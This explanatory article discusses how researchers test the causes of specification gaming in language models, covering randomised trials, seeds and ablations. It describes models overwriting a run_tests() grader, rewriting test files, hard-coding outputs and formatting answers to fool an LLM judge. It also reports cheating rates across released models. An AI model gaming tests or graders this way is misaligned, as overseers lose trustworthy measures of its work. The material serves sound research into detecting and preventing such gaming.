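# Randomised experiments on the causes of specification gaming in AI models

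## Specification gaming and what it takes to prove a cause

Specification gaming happens when an AI model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that grade its code instead of fixing the bug. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Some reserve that term for exploits that appear during training, but in practice researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They have proposed many causes, including flaws in the reward, bad training examples, reinforcement learning itself, and what a model has learned about its graders. To test a proposed cause, they vary whether it is present, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

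In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection. Each problem comes with unit tests, which each run a program on one input and compare the output with a stored answer. The researchers had a language model alter one test in each problem so that it expected a subtly wrong output. The model under test gets three attempts, and after each one it sees the expected and actual output of every test. A correct program fails the altered test. To pass every test, the model has to write deliberately wrong code, such as code that recognises the altered test's input and returns the wrong answer. In the default set-up, the prompt also offers a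 command for giving up, which gives the model an honest alternative. A model has gamed the specification if it submits a program that passes every test, including the altered one.

Other exploits are cruder. In one suite of coding problems in *SimHack* (2026), the model can overwrite the assertions, the lines in a test file that state the right answer. Models also use exploits that researchers did not plant. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's own scoring code or subverted the task set-up. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, which counts against the simplest explanation, that they could not tell what the user wanted.

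### Training, graders and the suspected causes

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then train it in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of tests, another language model, or a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. RL reasoning training uses RL on models that write out long chains of reasoning, largely on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

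A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, ending in one model. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data and the sampling of answers. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models, and sometimes the differences are large.

Any study of gaming needs two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training or evaluation uses. The true reward comes from a separate check of whether the model did the intended task. In the LiveCodeBench example, the proxy includes the wrong test, which a true check would leave out. When a model learns to game, its proxy reward rises without a matching rise in its true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that provoked this with graders that had known biases, one of them towards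 self-praise. From some point in training, the proxy reward kept climbing while the true reward fell or levelled off. A model's hack rate is the share of its answers that game the specification, as judged by a stated true check.

The main suspects are these:

- A loophole, meaning a flaw in the environment or grader, paid off during RL, and the habit carried over to other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's own statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote special cases for tests at least partly because RL had rewarded it for doing so.
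- The model imitated bad examples. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts an odd case at OpenAI, where models had learned in training to mention creatures. OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and the fixation spread. The habit was harmless, but a habit of gaming could travel the same way.
- RL reasoning training instils a persistent, goal-directed style of working that leads to exploits even if no loophole was ever rewarded.
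- The model has become able enough to find exploits. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).
- The model has picked up beliefs about reward and graders, for example that a loose automatic check is all that stands between an answer and full marks.
- Something in the request invites gaming, such as the wording of the prompt, the reasoning effort, or a task that nobody could complete honestly.

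*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that gaming is a structural consequence of optimising proxy objectives with capable models, and that no particular training choice is to blame, but its experiment does not establish this. The paper adapts a set of small grid puzzles in which the model sees one score while the experimenters also measure a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the puzzles, frontier models did well on the visible score and poorly on the hidden objective. However, these models had already had a great deal of other training, including RL, so their behaviour on a new task cannot show that earlier training choices were irrelevant.

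The suspected causes are not mutually exclusive. They also tend to imply that a recent reasoning model will game more than an older chat model, so observing that pattern does little to show which of them are responsible.

### Hack rates of released models

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. For 20 AI models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate in the table was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. xAI's Grok 4.7 came next with 50.9%.

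Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch announcement that it funds the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. It also sells private evaluations to developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each variant ran five times and that the uncertainty is wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Sampling error still cannot explain a gap between 1% and 60%.

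The gap is real, but it is almost no help in identifying causes. OpenAI and xAI trained their models with different data, RL environments, graders, amounts of computation and safety training, and any one or several of these could have produced the gap. The 20 models differ in far more than 20 ways, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of those differences. Comparing models from the same company only partly solves this problem. Faisal reports a rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but Anthropic changed more than one thing between the two releases. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the developer may have removed the cause of gaming or may have left it in place and trained the model to refrain from gaming.

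The ranking also depends on the test. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents ten categories of task in which they are expected to work honestly but have a planted opportunity to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on that benchmark, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, with Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models ranked ahead of Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different versions of some models, but both tested Opus 5.5, and its rates on the two tests differ by a factor of more than two and a half. The measured outcome therefore depends on which loopholes the test-makers planted.

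Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a narrower spread on another suite, with exploit rates across 13 models ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family. This comparison is fairer because it removes many of the differences between different companies' models.

### Four models before and after reinforcement learning

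Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues extended that idea. They tested four pairs of open-weight models on their suite of eight settings. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first one further: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think. Three of the settings are coding tasks. The other five include a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, and a customer-service agent that can withhold the rating link from angry customers.

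The later model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% (2.7 times the earlier model's rate). Averaged over models, the rate rose in every setting but one. It rose by about 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301%, or roughly fourfold, in the coding settings. Relative figures can make small changes look large when the baseline is low (a move from 1% to 4% is also fourfold), but the direction is consistent.

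This is much better evidence than a ranking of models. Each model is compared with its own successor, so whatever the two share, such as the architecture and the original pre-training, can't explain the difference. Gaming rose in all four pairs, which would happen one time in sixteen if a rise and a fall were equally likely. Something that changed between the first model and the second increases gaming. The authors attribute the increase to RL reasoning training, which is the obvious candidate, but several things change together from one release to the next, and the authors could not separate their effects.

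The OLMo pair showed the smallest rise. Its earlier model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two of the RL-trained models in the other pairs. The "before" model was therefore partly treated, and the four pairs are not quite independent pieces of evidence. The later model then received both RL and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the treatment was not RL alone.

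Part of the measured rise may also come from greater ability, with no change in willingness to exploit. Some of the earlier models struggled to make any headway in the more complicated settings, such as a data-entry task that requires a command line, and a model that cannot get as far as submitting answers cannot game the check on them. Low ability can make a result falsely reassuring too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reports no hacking in some of its short training runs, warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack."

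All four developers trained their models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and some added reward models on a wider range of tasks. The large rise in gaming in coding settings fits two explanations equally well. The models may have found loopholes in their coding environments during training and kept the habit, or they may never have gamed in training but learned, mostly on code, a general style of reasoning that made exploits more likely later. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer both explanations, and say in their limitations that they cannot tell how much each contributes without access to the frontier models' training environments and outputs. The difference matters to developers because patching the environments does nothing if the reasoning style is the cause.

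### Causes as comparisons between possible outcomes

A loophole caused a model to game if the same training run without the loophole would have produced a model that games less. Statisticians write this with two potential outcomes. For one run, let Y(1) be the resulting model's hack rate if the loophole is present, and Y(0) its hack rate if the loophole is absent. The effect for that run is Y(1) − Y(0). Each run either has the loophole or lacks it, so the experimenter sees only one of the two numbers and cannot calculate the effect for a single run. However, an experiment can estimate the average effect over many runs, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average.

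An invented example with four runs, in which an all-knowing observer can see both outcomes, shows how this works.

| Run | Hack rate without the loophole, Y(0) | Hack rate with it, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| B | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| D | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Average | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The experimenter can give the loophole to two runs and leave the other two unchanged. Runs that get the same treatment form an arm. If the experimenter gives the loophole to B and D, the runs with the highest baselines, the loophole arm averages 65% and the other arm 5%. The apparent effect is 60 points, three times the true effect, and the experimenter could not detect the error from the data.

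In general, the difference between the arms equals the average effect on the treated runs plus the selection bias, which is the gap between the two arms' baselines, E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]. This bias can be very large in a comparison of released models, because there is no reason to think that Grok and GPT would have the same hack rate if their developers had used the same RL environments. It is much smaller in the before-and-after pairs, but it still arises wherever something besides RL changed between the two models.

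Random assignment removes the bias on average. There are six ways to choose two runs out of four, and in the invented example they produce differences of 10, −20, 60, −20, 60 and 30 points. Random assignment makes all six equally likely, and their mean is 20. The same holds for any number of runs. If m of n runs are chosen at random for treatment, each run has a chance of m/n of being in the treated arm. The expected mean of that arm is (1/m) × (m/n) × the sum of all the Y(1) values, which is the average of Y(1) over all n runs, including those that did not get the treatment. The same reasoning gives the average of Y(0) for the other arm, so the expected difference in arm means is the average effect. This proof does not require a model of how gaming arises or a list of confounders.

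Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate only if each run's outcome doesn't depend on what the other runs received. Even then, a single experiment can be misleading, as in the example, where two of the six allocations give an estimated effect of minus 20, which has the wrong sign. Random assignment prevents errors from systematically favouring one direction, but their size depends on the number of runs.

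### What randomisation adds when the experimenter controls the code

Unlike a doctor, who cannot make two patients identical, a machine-learning researcher can start two runs from the same base model, with the same data and settings, and change one line. The usual experiment in the field is therefore an ablation, which compares a set-up with the same set-up minus one component, often with a single run on each side. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) controlled its comparisons tightly, giving every condition the same RL budget and optimiser settings. It also started with models from late 2024, before RL on checkable answers became a routine part of training, because earlier RL might have interacted with or masked the hacking under study.

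Even with this kind of control, chance still affects each training run, and in RL it can decide the result, because a model can only be rewarded for a loophole that it stumbles on. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten seeds at each of two values of a training coefficient, λ. At λ = 0, seven runs ended in hacking (one had a pass rate of 98.3% on the visible tests and 1.7% on all tests), two collapsed and solved nothing, and one stayed honest. At λ = 10, two ended in hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. The coefficient seems to matter a good deal, but a one-run ablation could have missed its effect. If a team drew one of the ten runs at each value, only the λ = 0 run would hack in 56% of draws (0.7 × 0.8). In 38%, both runs or neither would hack, and in 6% only the λ = 10 run would, which would suggest the opposite effect. Grading ten thousand more answers from the same two models would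 not help, because that only measures those two models more precisely.

Using the same seed for the treatment and control runs is a weak remedy. Once the treatment changes a single sampled answer, the next update to the model differs, then the next batch of answers, and soon the two runs share little except their starting point. In the *hacktrace* table, runs with six of the ten seeds hack at λ = 0 but not at λ = 10, three seeds show no difference, and seed 5 shows the reverse. Even two runs with the same seed and settings can diverge. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that a fixed seed does not remove all the randomness in PyTorch and Stable-Baselines3, two widely used software libraries.

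Running several fresh seeds in each arm deals with this source of error, and the seeds do not need to be randomly assigned. Seed numbers are interchangeable, so if the code is identical apart from the treatment, ten arbitrary seeds in each arm give an unbiased comparison. Random assignment guards against differences that the code does not control. For example, a team may do all its control runs in March and all its treated runs in April, after a library update or on a different type of chip. The arms then differ in more than the treatment. Assigning runs to machines and time slots at random breaks the link between these differences and the treatment.

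The researcher's own choices are harder to see and probably do more damage. The researcher decides which crashed run to restart, when a run has trained long enough, whether a collapsed model counts, and on which arm to tune the learning rate. Someone who expects the loophole to matter can make each of these decisions in good faith and still bias the result. Random assignment does not prevent this by itself. The team also has to write down beforehand which runs it will include, how it will randomly assign them to arms, how it will handle failures, and that it will count every run in its assigned arm. A randomised trial is this whole procedure, applied to enough runs to show the variation within each arm. A one-run ablation also compares treatment with control, but it cannot distinguish the treatment's effect from chance variation between runs.

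Few published experiments on specification gaming go this far. Most are controlled comparisons with few seeds, and the papers seldom call them randomised trials. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes its pilot results as mostly single-seed. *SimHack* has ten seeds per model in one of its two suites, which is more than is usual in this field.

Some experiments use formal random assignment, sometimes at a level below the training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies short strings, such as a stock opening phrase or plain gibberish, that a language model acting as judge may wrongly accept as a correct answer. It sorts the strings into 14 families, splits the families at random into three groups, and mixes each group into the fine-tuning data at a different dose. The groups rotate over three seeds so that every family gets every dose, and a control uses the same data with no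 examples replaced. The random split keeps the experimenters' hunches about which strings would do best from biasing the comparison of doses. However, all 14 families compete within each run, as the paper notes, so one family's success can depend on the doses of the others. The simple argument for unbiasedness holds only if there is no such dependence.

### Sufficient, necessary and contributing causes

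People who argue over whether RL "causes" gaming often mean different things by the word. In a given set-up, a factor is sufficient if every run with it ends in gaming, and necessary if no run without it ends in gaming. It contributes if it raises the average level of gaming, so that E[Y(1)] is greater than E[Y(0)]. A contributing cause doesn't have to be sufficient or necessary.

The *hacktrace* runs illustrate the difference between sufficient, necessary and contributing causes. Setting λ to 0 was not sufficient for hacking, since three of the ten runs with that setting did not end in hacking. It was not necessary either, since two runs at λ = 10 did. If the difference between seven and two is real, setting λ to 0 contributed to hacking. One counterexample can refute a claim of sufficiency or necessity, provided the measurement is sound. Randomisation matters most for claims of contribution,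 because they need a fair comparison of averages.

By the same test, RL reasoning training is not necessary for gaming. The earlier models in the four pairs must already have gamed at rates above zero, because a relative rise can't be computed from a baseline of zero. (The OLMo model is doubtful evidence because it learned from the outputs of RL-trained models.) The pairs make it likely that RL reasoning training contributes to gaming, but they don't show which part of the training is responsible.

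Causes can also work only in combination. Suppose a model can be rewarded for overwriting test assertions only if the test file is unlocked and the model is capable enough to find it. Locking the file would then remove all of the gaming, and so would using a weaker model. Each factor accounts for 100% of the effect, so the effect can't be divided into a share due to the loophole and a share due to the model's ability. An experiment that varied only the loophole, using a model too weak to exploit it, would find an effect of zero. Researchers could easily conclude that the loophole doesn't cause gaming, even though it does in every stronger model.

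## Switching a loophole or bad examples on and off during training

Loopholes and bad examples are the easiest suspected causes to switch on and off during training. A loophole may be a few lines of code in the environment, and a bad example is one row in a dataset, so researchers can add or delete either without changing anything else.

### The overwrite-tests environment

*Steering RL Training*, a blog post from late 2025, presents a small environment of this kind. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, trains on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. A run takes about three hours on four high-end chips. The environment grades each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which contains the problem's test cases.

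The loophole exists because the environment defines run_tests() before it runs the model's code. If that code contains its own function called run_tests(), the new definition replaces the original. The environment then calls the model's version, and the answer earns full marks unless it raises an error. A developer could easily make this mistake. The prompt states only that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", without mentioning that the model's code can replace that function.

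The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. In each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, for a total of 51,200 answers per run. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and makes the above-average answers more likely. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5.

Under these settings, a rare exploit can become common because a single instance can dominate what the model learns from a problem. Suppose a problem is so hard that all 16 answers are honest failures. Each gets a reward of 0.5, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one of the 16 answers instead overwrites run_tests(), it gets 3.5 while the other 15 still get 0.5. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so the exploit gets a score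 of √15, or about 3.9, and each honest failure gets about −0.26.

Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, an attempt occurs about once every four or five steps. In all three training runs, each with a different seed, the model was hacking by around step 80 to 100.

An answer counts as a hack only if it passes the model's own run_tests() and fails the full set of original tests. At test time, the researchers replaced the name run_tests() with one drawn from ten similar names, so that a model that had only memorised the name would not be counted as hacking. They left the loophole open during testing for every arm, including the models trained without it.

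| Arm | Evaluator's name in the training prompt | Overwriting pays during training | Hack rate at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no training | no training | 0.09%, including attempts |
| Trained without the loophole | no | no | about 0% |
| Trained with the loophole | yes | yes | about 79% |
| Not reported | yes | no | unknown |

In another 14% of cases, the models trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly and overwrote the function anyway. In total, they tried to replace their own grader about 93% of the time.

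The arm without the loophole is the most important evidence for the causal claim. It used the same problems, algorithm and number of steps, so RL on hard coding problems did not produce this exploit by itself. The result only slightly helps settle whether rewarded loopholes or a general style of reasoning explain gaming in released models. The runs were short, and the researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment barely tested the second explanation.

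The last row of the table shows a weakness. The training prompts without the loophole also omitted the sentence naming the evaluation function, so the trained arms differed in two ways. The 79-point difference is therefore the combined effect of the name and the loophole, although it is hard to see how the name alone could teach a model to overwrite a function when doing so earned no reward. An arm that named the function but protected it from overwriting would have separated the two effects and taken a few more three-hour runs.

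*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten seeds and 400 steps. All ten runs with an open loophole ended in hacking on the standard problems. The model solved 20% of these problems before training. The models trained without the loophole became much better at honest coding, so their lack of hacking wasn't due to a failure to learn.

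The team then switched to easier problems, of which the untrained model solves 49%. Only six of the ten runs ended in hacking, and extending the training to 800 steps changed little. The reason may be how GRPO scores answers. If eight of the 16 answers are correct and one is a hack, the hack scores about 0.9 instead of 3.9, and each correct answer gets the same score as the hack. In these runs, the open loophole was therefore enough to cause hacking on hard problems, but not always on easier ones.

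### Did the model misread its instructions?

The prompt mentions a function called run_tests(), and the model may have taken this as a request to write one, in which case it wasn't gaming anything.

Before training, the model was given the same sentence and wrote such a function in fewer than one in a thousand answers. This is evidence against the simple version of the objection, that the wording alone was enough to confuse the model. The models trained without the loophole behaved the same way, so extra coding practice didn't create the confusion either.

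Neither comparison rules out a subtler version, because neither arm ever rewarded writing the function. When the loophole is open, a model that supplies a test function without trying to cheat still gets full reward, and it may learn to treat supplying one as part of the task. The researchers therefore tried two reworded prompts. One explained that run_tests() checks the solution with assertions and raises an error if any test fails. The other explicitly warned the model that a function of that name would overwrite the one used to check its solutions. Hacking still appeared within 200 steps under both prompts.

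With the explanation of assertions, the hack rate was about 21%, compared with 79% under the original wording. The team ran each version only once, so we can't tell whether the drop was chance or whether misunderstanding accounted for much of the original behaviour.

The hacks themselves are also mixed evidence. Some are hard to read as honest attempts at testing, such as test functions that returned immediately without testing anything, or that contained wrong expected values matching the model's own faulty solution. Others could be carelessness, such as functions that printed results instead of checking them, or that tried only the examples from the problem statement.

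A model that replaces its grader because it is confused is still gaming, since its designers didn't intend that, but the remedy depends on whether the model was confused. A clearer prompt could fix a misunderstanding but would do little about a model that overwrites the tests after an explicit warning.

The post was mainly meant to compare countermeasures, including penalising detected hacks, excluding answers with detected hacks from training, and inoculation prompting. A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical-chat environment that partly rewards sycophancy.

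### Bad examples as the switch

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) left a loophole open throughout and varied the examples that the models imitated before RL. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. It can answer honestly by filling in a valid expression, or hack the task by changing the puzzle's numbers or target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the test file reports success. The true reward, which is not used in training, checks the expression against the original puzzle. This check is exact and takes little compute.

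The bad examples got into the training data by accident. Developers often prepare a model for RL by fine-tuning it on answers from a stronger model (distillation). The team collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated in ways that also passed the test, so filtering on this proxy reward could not remove the cheats. They made up about 1.2% of the final dataset, or roughly 190 examples.

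The team first trained eight models with RL alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned those six on the contaminated dataset and ran RL again. All six began RL with hack rates near zero, but the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next word, and 85.0% when it sampled more freely.

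The effect of the bad examples appeared only once RL began to reward the behaviour, so the examples would have seemed harmless if the models had been tested straight after fine-tuning.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Yet Qwen3-4B hacked in every unmonitored run on the standard LeetCode problems, without any bad examples. How easily a model learns to game seems to depend on the loophole as well as the model.

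Fine-tuning before RL adds thousands of honest demonstrations along with the cheats, so comparing it with RL alone doesn't isolate the effect of the cheats. Fine-tuning of any kind might have made the models more prone to hack. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by deleting every cheat from the dataset and repeating the same fine-tuning and RL. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on that model. Since the two datasets differ by about 1% of their rows, this comparison comes close to changing only the cheats. However, they ran it on a single model, which they chose because it was among the most susceptible.

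#### How much contamination it takes

The team also varied the share of cheats, building datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats and the rest were honest. They then put three small models through fine-tuning and RL. All three started hacking latest when 5% of the examples were cheats. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate ended near 80% at all three shares. The other two models' rates levelled off lower at 5%, at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with roughly 45% to 52% at the higher shares.

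The paper concludes that the share of cheats is the causal factor, and contrasts this with earlier work in which a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. The design can't support that contrast because the total is fixed at 2,000 examples. The three doses contain 100, 200 and 400 cheats, so the share and the number double together. To tell their effects apart, the team would have to keep the number of cheats fixed and vary the number of honest examples.

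The dose experiment also had no 0% dose at this dataset size, and one result suggests that it would have been informative. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after RL alone. If the dose experiment used the same version, then the model hacked much less after fine-tuning on a dataset with 5% cheats than it did without fine-tuning. The honest 95% may have taught it to solve the puzzles, which would leave it less to gain from cheating. The experiment shows that more cheats among the examples lead to earlier hacking, and usually to more of it, but not whether a lightly contaminated dataset is worse for this model than no dataset.

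#### What the models learned from the cheats

The examples may also influence which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, never did so and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

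The habit did carry over to a different kind of task. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a language-model judge flagged answers that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed results. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over the two stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after RL. In training, these models had learned to edit a test file, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers, so they had learned something more general than editing that file.

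### Removing the bad answers

Removing a suspected cause tests whether it is necessary. Deleting o4-mini's cheats stopped the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the cheats were necessary for that model in that set-up. Bad examples are not always necessary, though, since two of the eight models learned to hack without any.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested a more basic assumption, that a model learns to game only when training rewards or demonstrates gaming answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with one wrong test each, much like the altered LiveCodeBench problems, and counted any special case written to pass a test as a hack. They then followed three steps:

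1. They generated answers under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model did the first check. One of the researchers then looked through a large number of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that it had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.
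3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those answers with the system prompt deleted, so that the model appeared to have produced them without encouragement.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had imitated was honest. The control model, trained on the same honest answers but with the system prompt kept during training, hacked less than before. The two trained arms differ only in the prompt attached to the data, so the difference in hacking can be attributed to the prompt.

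The team repeated the comparison with other OpenAI models, still using GPT-4o-mini's answers. Training with the prompt deleted raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. Whether honest data raises or lowers a model's hack rate therefore seems to depend on its starting rate. In every model, though, training without the prompt left more hacking than training with it.

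Training on hacks without the prompt that encouraged hacking produced the most hacking of all. The post points out that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. That comparison deserves less weight because, as a commenter objected, its training on hacks kept the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to.

#### Rival explanations

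The researchers think the reasoning in the training examples caused this result. Each example contained the model's reasoning as well as its final code, and the filter checked only the code. According to a language-model judge, the model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect expectations and then wrote the correct function. Training on such passages could teach a model to consider hacking more often, which may lead it to hack more often.

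Several other explanations compete with this one:

- The filter may have let some hacks through. The dataset was small enough for a good deal of checking by hand, and the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version in which the model picked one of two programs, so nobody had to judge what counted as a hack.
- The data may carry a hidden statistical trace of the prompted model, which only a model of the same origin would pick up. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The effect carried over to other base models, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, which leaves room for a partial role.
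- Filtering may have selected an odd set of problems, namely those on which hacking is unnatural. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because most problems then yield at least one honest answer.
- Fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote under a special prompt, with the prompt removed, is a known way to make it behave as if the prompt were still there. Everything the model wrote under the encouraging prompt may carry some of its influence, whether or not the final answer was a hack.

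The last explanation overlaps with the researchers' own. Several commenters suggested adding an arm fine-tuned on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the rise in hacking disappeared in that arm, the reasoning would be the likely cause. The team agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. A commenter also asked how many seeds the results were based on, and the reply did not include a number.

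The outcome is also ambiguous, because a model that special-cases a wrong test may be cheating or may be doing what the tests seem to require. *Steering RL Training* avoided wrong tests because they can confuse a model about what the user wants. Some of the extra "hacks" could therefore reflect a greater readiness to treat the tests as instructions.

Still, the result shows that hacking can rise even when training contains no hacks. The researchers say that their exact procedure is almost certainly not why released models game their specifications. But even a perfect detector of bad answers may not be enough to prevent gaming if training also strengthens the reasoning that leads to them. Azarbal later described the reverse procedure, in which a model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers under more permissive prompts.

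### A judge replaced after the fact

Removing a loophole is much less informative when it is done after the fact, with no comparison run alongside. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case. Su was training four models on four mixtures of rewards (16 runs) for a project on teaching models when to decline a question. In some of the mixtures, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer to a factual question was correct.

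One run, which trained Qwen3-4B only on these judged questions, went wrong. The model stayed at its starting level for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions outside the training data, then rose sharply from about 5% to about 95%. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The post doesn't explain the gap between 95% and 31.3%. The model had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections, a style the judge graded leniently.

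Su presents good evidence of the judge's bias. GPT-4o added headings and bullets to answers from the different models, leaving the content alone, and the same judge graded them again. Scores for models that hadn't learned the trick rose by about 7 to 13 percentage points. If the content really was unchanged, the formatting must have raised the scores.

Su then replaced the training judge. The old judge used a long prompt with worked examples, and the new one uses a five-line prompt to check whether the answer matches the reference. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the behaviour again. This suggests, but does not prove, that the old judge caused the gaming and the new one stopped it.

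The first half is plausible, but the evidence for the second half is weak because the behaviour was rare even with the old judge. Four of the 16 runs trained only on mathematics, without the judge, so only one of the 12 runs trained with the judge showed it. If the new judge made no difference and each later run had the same one-in-12 chance, there would be about a 35% chance that 12 further runs all looked normal. It would take 35 normal runs to bring that chance below 5%, and even this assumes that the one-in-12 rate is exact, although it is estimated from a single event.

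The later runs also differed in their models, data and prompts, any of which could have made the exploit less likely. Su replaced the judge just after an unusual event, and unusual events tend not to recur even if nothing is changed. The new judge also grades the evaluations, so if a model had gradually learned to exploit it, the result would look much like real improvement.

A concurrent control would remove most of these doubts. Su could retrain Qwen3-4B on the judged questions with, say, ten new seeds under each judge, keep everything else the same, and count how many answers contain the reference answer. If hacking appears under the old judge but not the new one, the change of judge is the obvious explanation. If it appears under neither, the original run was probably a rare accident. Khalifa and colleagues had a concurrent control because they ran the same fine-tuning and RL on the filtered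 and unfiltered data.

### What makes a good switch

A good switch changes only one thing, so researchers need to compare the two set-ups line by line, including the prompts, and add an arm for anything else that had to change. Differences that result from the switch itself should stay. For example, a model with an open loophole collects more reward and gets a learning signal from problems it can't solve. These differences are part of how the loophole works, so equalising them would remove some of the effect under study. The missing function name in the overwrite-tests prompts is not a result of the switch, because the researchers made that change themselves.

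Researchers also need to verify that the model is using the loophole, which can be open in the code without appearing in any answer. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open-source research group EleutherAI tried to elicit hacking directly through RL, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and failed. A null result like this can mean that rewarding an exploit has no lasting effect, or that the model never found the exploit and so never got the reward. To help distinguish these, researchers can submit a hand-written hack to confirm that it earns full marks, and log how many answers use the loophole at each step.

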